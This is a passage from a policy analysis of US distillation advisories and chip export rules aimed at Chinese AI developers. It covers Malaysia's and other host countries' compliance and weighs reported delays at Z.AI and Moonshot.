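No comparable rule makes it an offence to run a model whose developer distilled Claude. A foreign company that read the September advisory can keep using Kimi K3 without risking a US penalty. The advisory could matter later if Congress or Commerce attaches consequences to dealing with the six firms, since an American supplier could hardly claim not to know about the accusation.

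A warning also starts a public record. The files behind Entity List decisions and sanctions are often classified, and Just Security argues that the reports required by H.R. 8283 would make part of that work public. Mistakes in the public record, however, could help a company fight sanctions in court. The September advisory, for example, lists sources for DeepSeek's models that do not fit their release dates. In 2021 the Chinese phone maker Xiaomi persuaded an American judge to block its designation as a military company because the government's evidence was weak.

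Threats can also lose force if they aren't carried out. More than four months after Bessent spoke, the companies had seen no penalty for distillation. But they had seen Washington list Megaspeed over chips, which may be a better sign of its priorities than the threats.

### Malaysia and other host countries

Malaysia has more to lose from the November rule than any other country in South-East Asia, according to CIMB, a Malaysian bank. In the bank's worst case, with a six-month disruption to data centres and a quarter of construction postponed, Malaysia's economic growth would be 0.19 percentage points lower in 2027. Data centres and cloud projects made up RM123.5 billion of the RM350.4 billion in investment that the country approved in the first nine months of 2026.

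On 18 November, the day before the US chip rule took effect, Malaysia's trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, told data centre operators to comply and said Malaysia would ask Washington to clarify the licensing requirements. But he said Malaysia had received no evidence that data centre tenants had illegally re-exported chips. "We cannot simply accuse," he said, according to CNA's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules*. A week later the second finance minister, Amir Hamzah Azizan, said "We will comply" in an interview that Bloomberg reported in The Straits Times' *Malaysia talks with US on AI chip curbs, tightens controls*.

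After the Megaspeed listing, Malaysia's trade ministry arranged for data centre operators to be told not to serve the seven listed entities. By contrast, no government is known to have acted publicly on the distillation warnings in the seven months after the April cable. Malaysia had stronger reasons to act on the chips, because Commerce had named companies in Malaysia and the country's data centres need American hardware. The Bureau of Industry and Security's rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), had also listed import restrictions and a lower status in the US export system among the possible consequences for countries that tolerate evasion. The published passages of the April cable contain nothing as specific.

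Malaysia may not be able to do all it has promised. The ministry did not yet know which data centre customers were based in China, according to The Straits Times' *Not all data centres need to declare GPUs under new US rule* (2026). Operators had not previously had to disclose this, and most have confidentiality agreements with their clients. A company that only rents out space and electricity may not know who ultimately uses the machines. The government expects to put a data centre bill to parliament in 2027, probably after BIS's February deadline.

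Some governments that had just sided with Washington also face new restrictions. Singapore, the UAE and Israel signed the San Francisco Declaration on protecting sensitive technology on the day BIS released its rule. Singapore was also investigating Megaspeed alongside the US authorities. Companies now need licences to send advanced chips to Singapore and, in many cases, the UAE. Holland & Knight reports that Israeli chip designers cannot qualify for one of the rule's main exemptions, though they may seek individual approval.

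Data centres elsewhere in Asia have started looking for American customers to replace Chinese ones. The hourly price of renting an Nvidia B300 chip fell from $7.72 at the end of October to $7.19 in late November, according to an index cited in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). Either lower Chinese demand or new supply could explain the fall.

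### What has slowed Chinese developers

The best public evidence that any of these measures is working is a Reuters report of 26 November, carried by The Business Times. It attributes the delays at Z.AI and Moonshot to different causes.

| Reported effect | Cause given | Status in late November | Who said so |
|---|---|---|---|
| Z.AI missed its November date for GLM-5.5 | Partly US companies' safeguards against distillation | Had happened | Two people on the delay, one on the cause |
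| GLM-5.5 may slip to early 2027 or later | The US computing rule | A forecast | One person |
| Moonshot's major releases may come 12 months or more apart instead of six | Losing all access to overseas computing | A forecast that depends on a complete cut-off | A person familiar with Moonshot |

The dates are a reason to consider the causes of the delay separately. Z.AI had planned to release GLM-5.5, which has roughly 3 trillion weights, in November. The computing rule took effect only on the 19th, and the model takes months to train, so the rule is unlikely to have caused most of the delay. OpenAI and Anthropic had been strengthening their defences for much longer. After missing the November date, Z.AI still hoped to release the model by the end of the year, but the source thought the computing rule now threatened that date too.

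All of Reuters' sources were anonymous, and Z.AI did not immediately comment. An insider may prefer to blame American safeguards for a delay that had other causes, since a 3-trillion-weight model is hard to train even with enough chips. But anyone who blames safeguards against distillation for a delay is also admitting that the developer relied on distillation. That admission is embarrassing for someone close to Z.AI, which makes it more credible. It also gives some independent support to the agencies' charge against the company, for which there had been little public evidence.

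Reuters concluded more broadly that the safeguards have slowed Chinese AI development, but the details it published support this for only one model at one company. Z.AI released another model, GLM-5.4, on 23 November. It has 750 billion weights, and the company says a new design lets it match models with 2 to 3 trillion. If that is true, the delay to GLM-5.5 matters less to Z.AI's customers.

Even a confirmed delay would not show that the government's warnings caused it, since Reuters credits the companies' own safeguards. Fedasiuk expects that stopping distillation would slow Chinese progress but not end it, because Chinese laboratories do serious research of their own. He attributes DeepSeek R1's efficiency mainly to a change in reinforcement learning.

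Moonshot's estimate assumes that it loses all its overseas computing. That might not happen under the rule, because BIS may grant licences and smaller amounts fall below the limit. Paul Triolo, a partner at the consulting firm DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, told VOA that Moonshot and Alibaba depend more than other developers on overseas data centres with Nvidia chips. He expects the effect to vary by company. Z.AI and DeepSeek have been working with Huawei to train on its Ascend chips, so they may have more alternatives.

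That work could weaken American chip controls over time. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told VOA that developers who have already adapted to Chinese hardware will have a head start, and that the change could make the industry less vulnerable to foreign restrictions. Triolo says Chinese chipmakers still struggle to supply enough computing for training, and he calls 2027 "a critical year" for finding out whether Huawei's systems can sustain long training runs.
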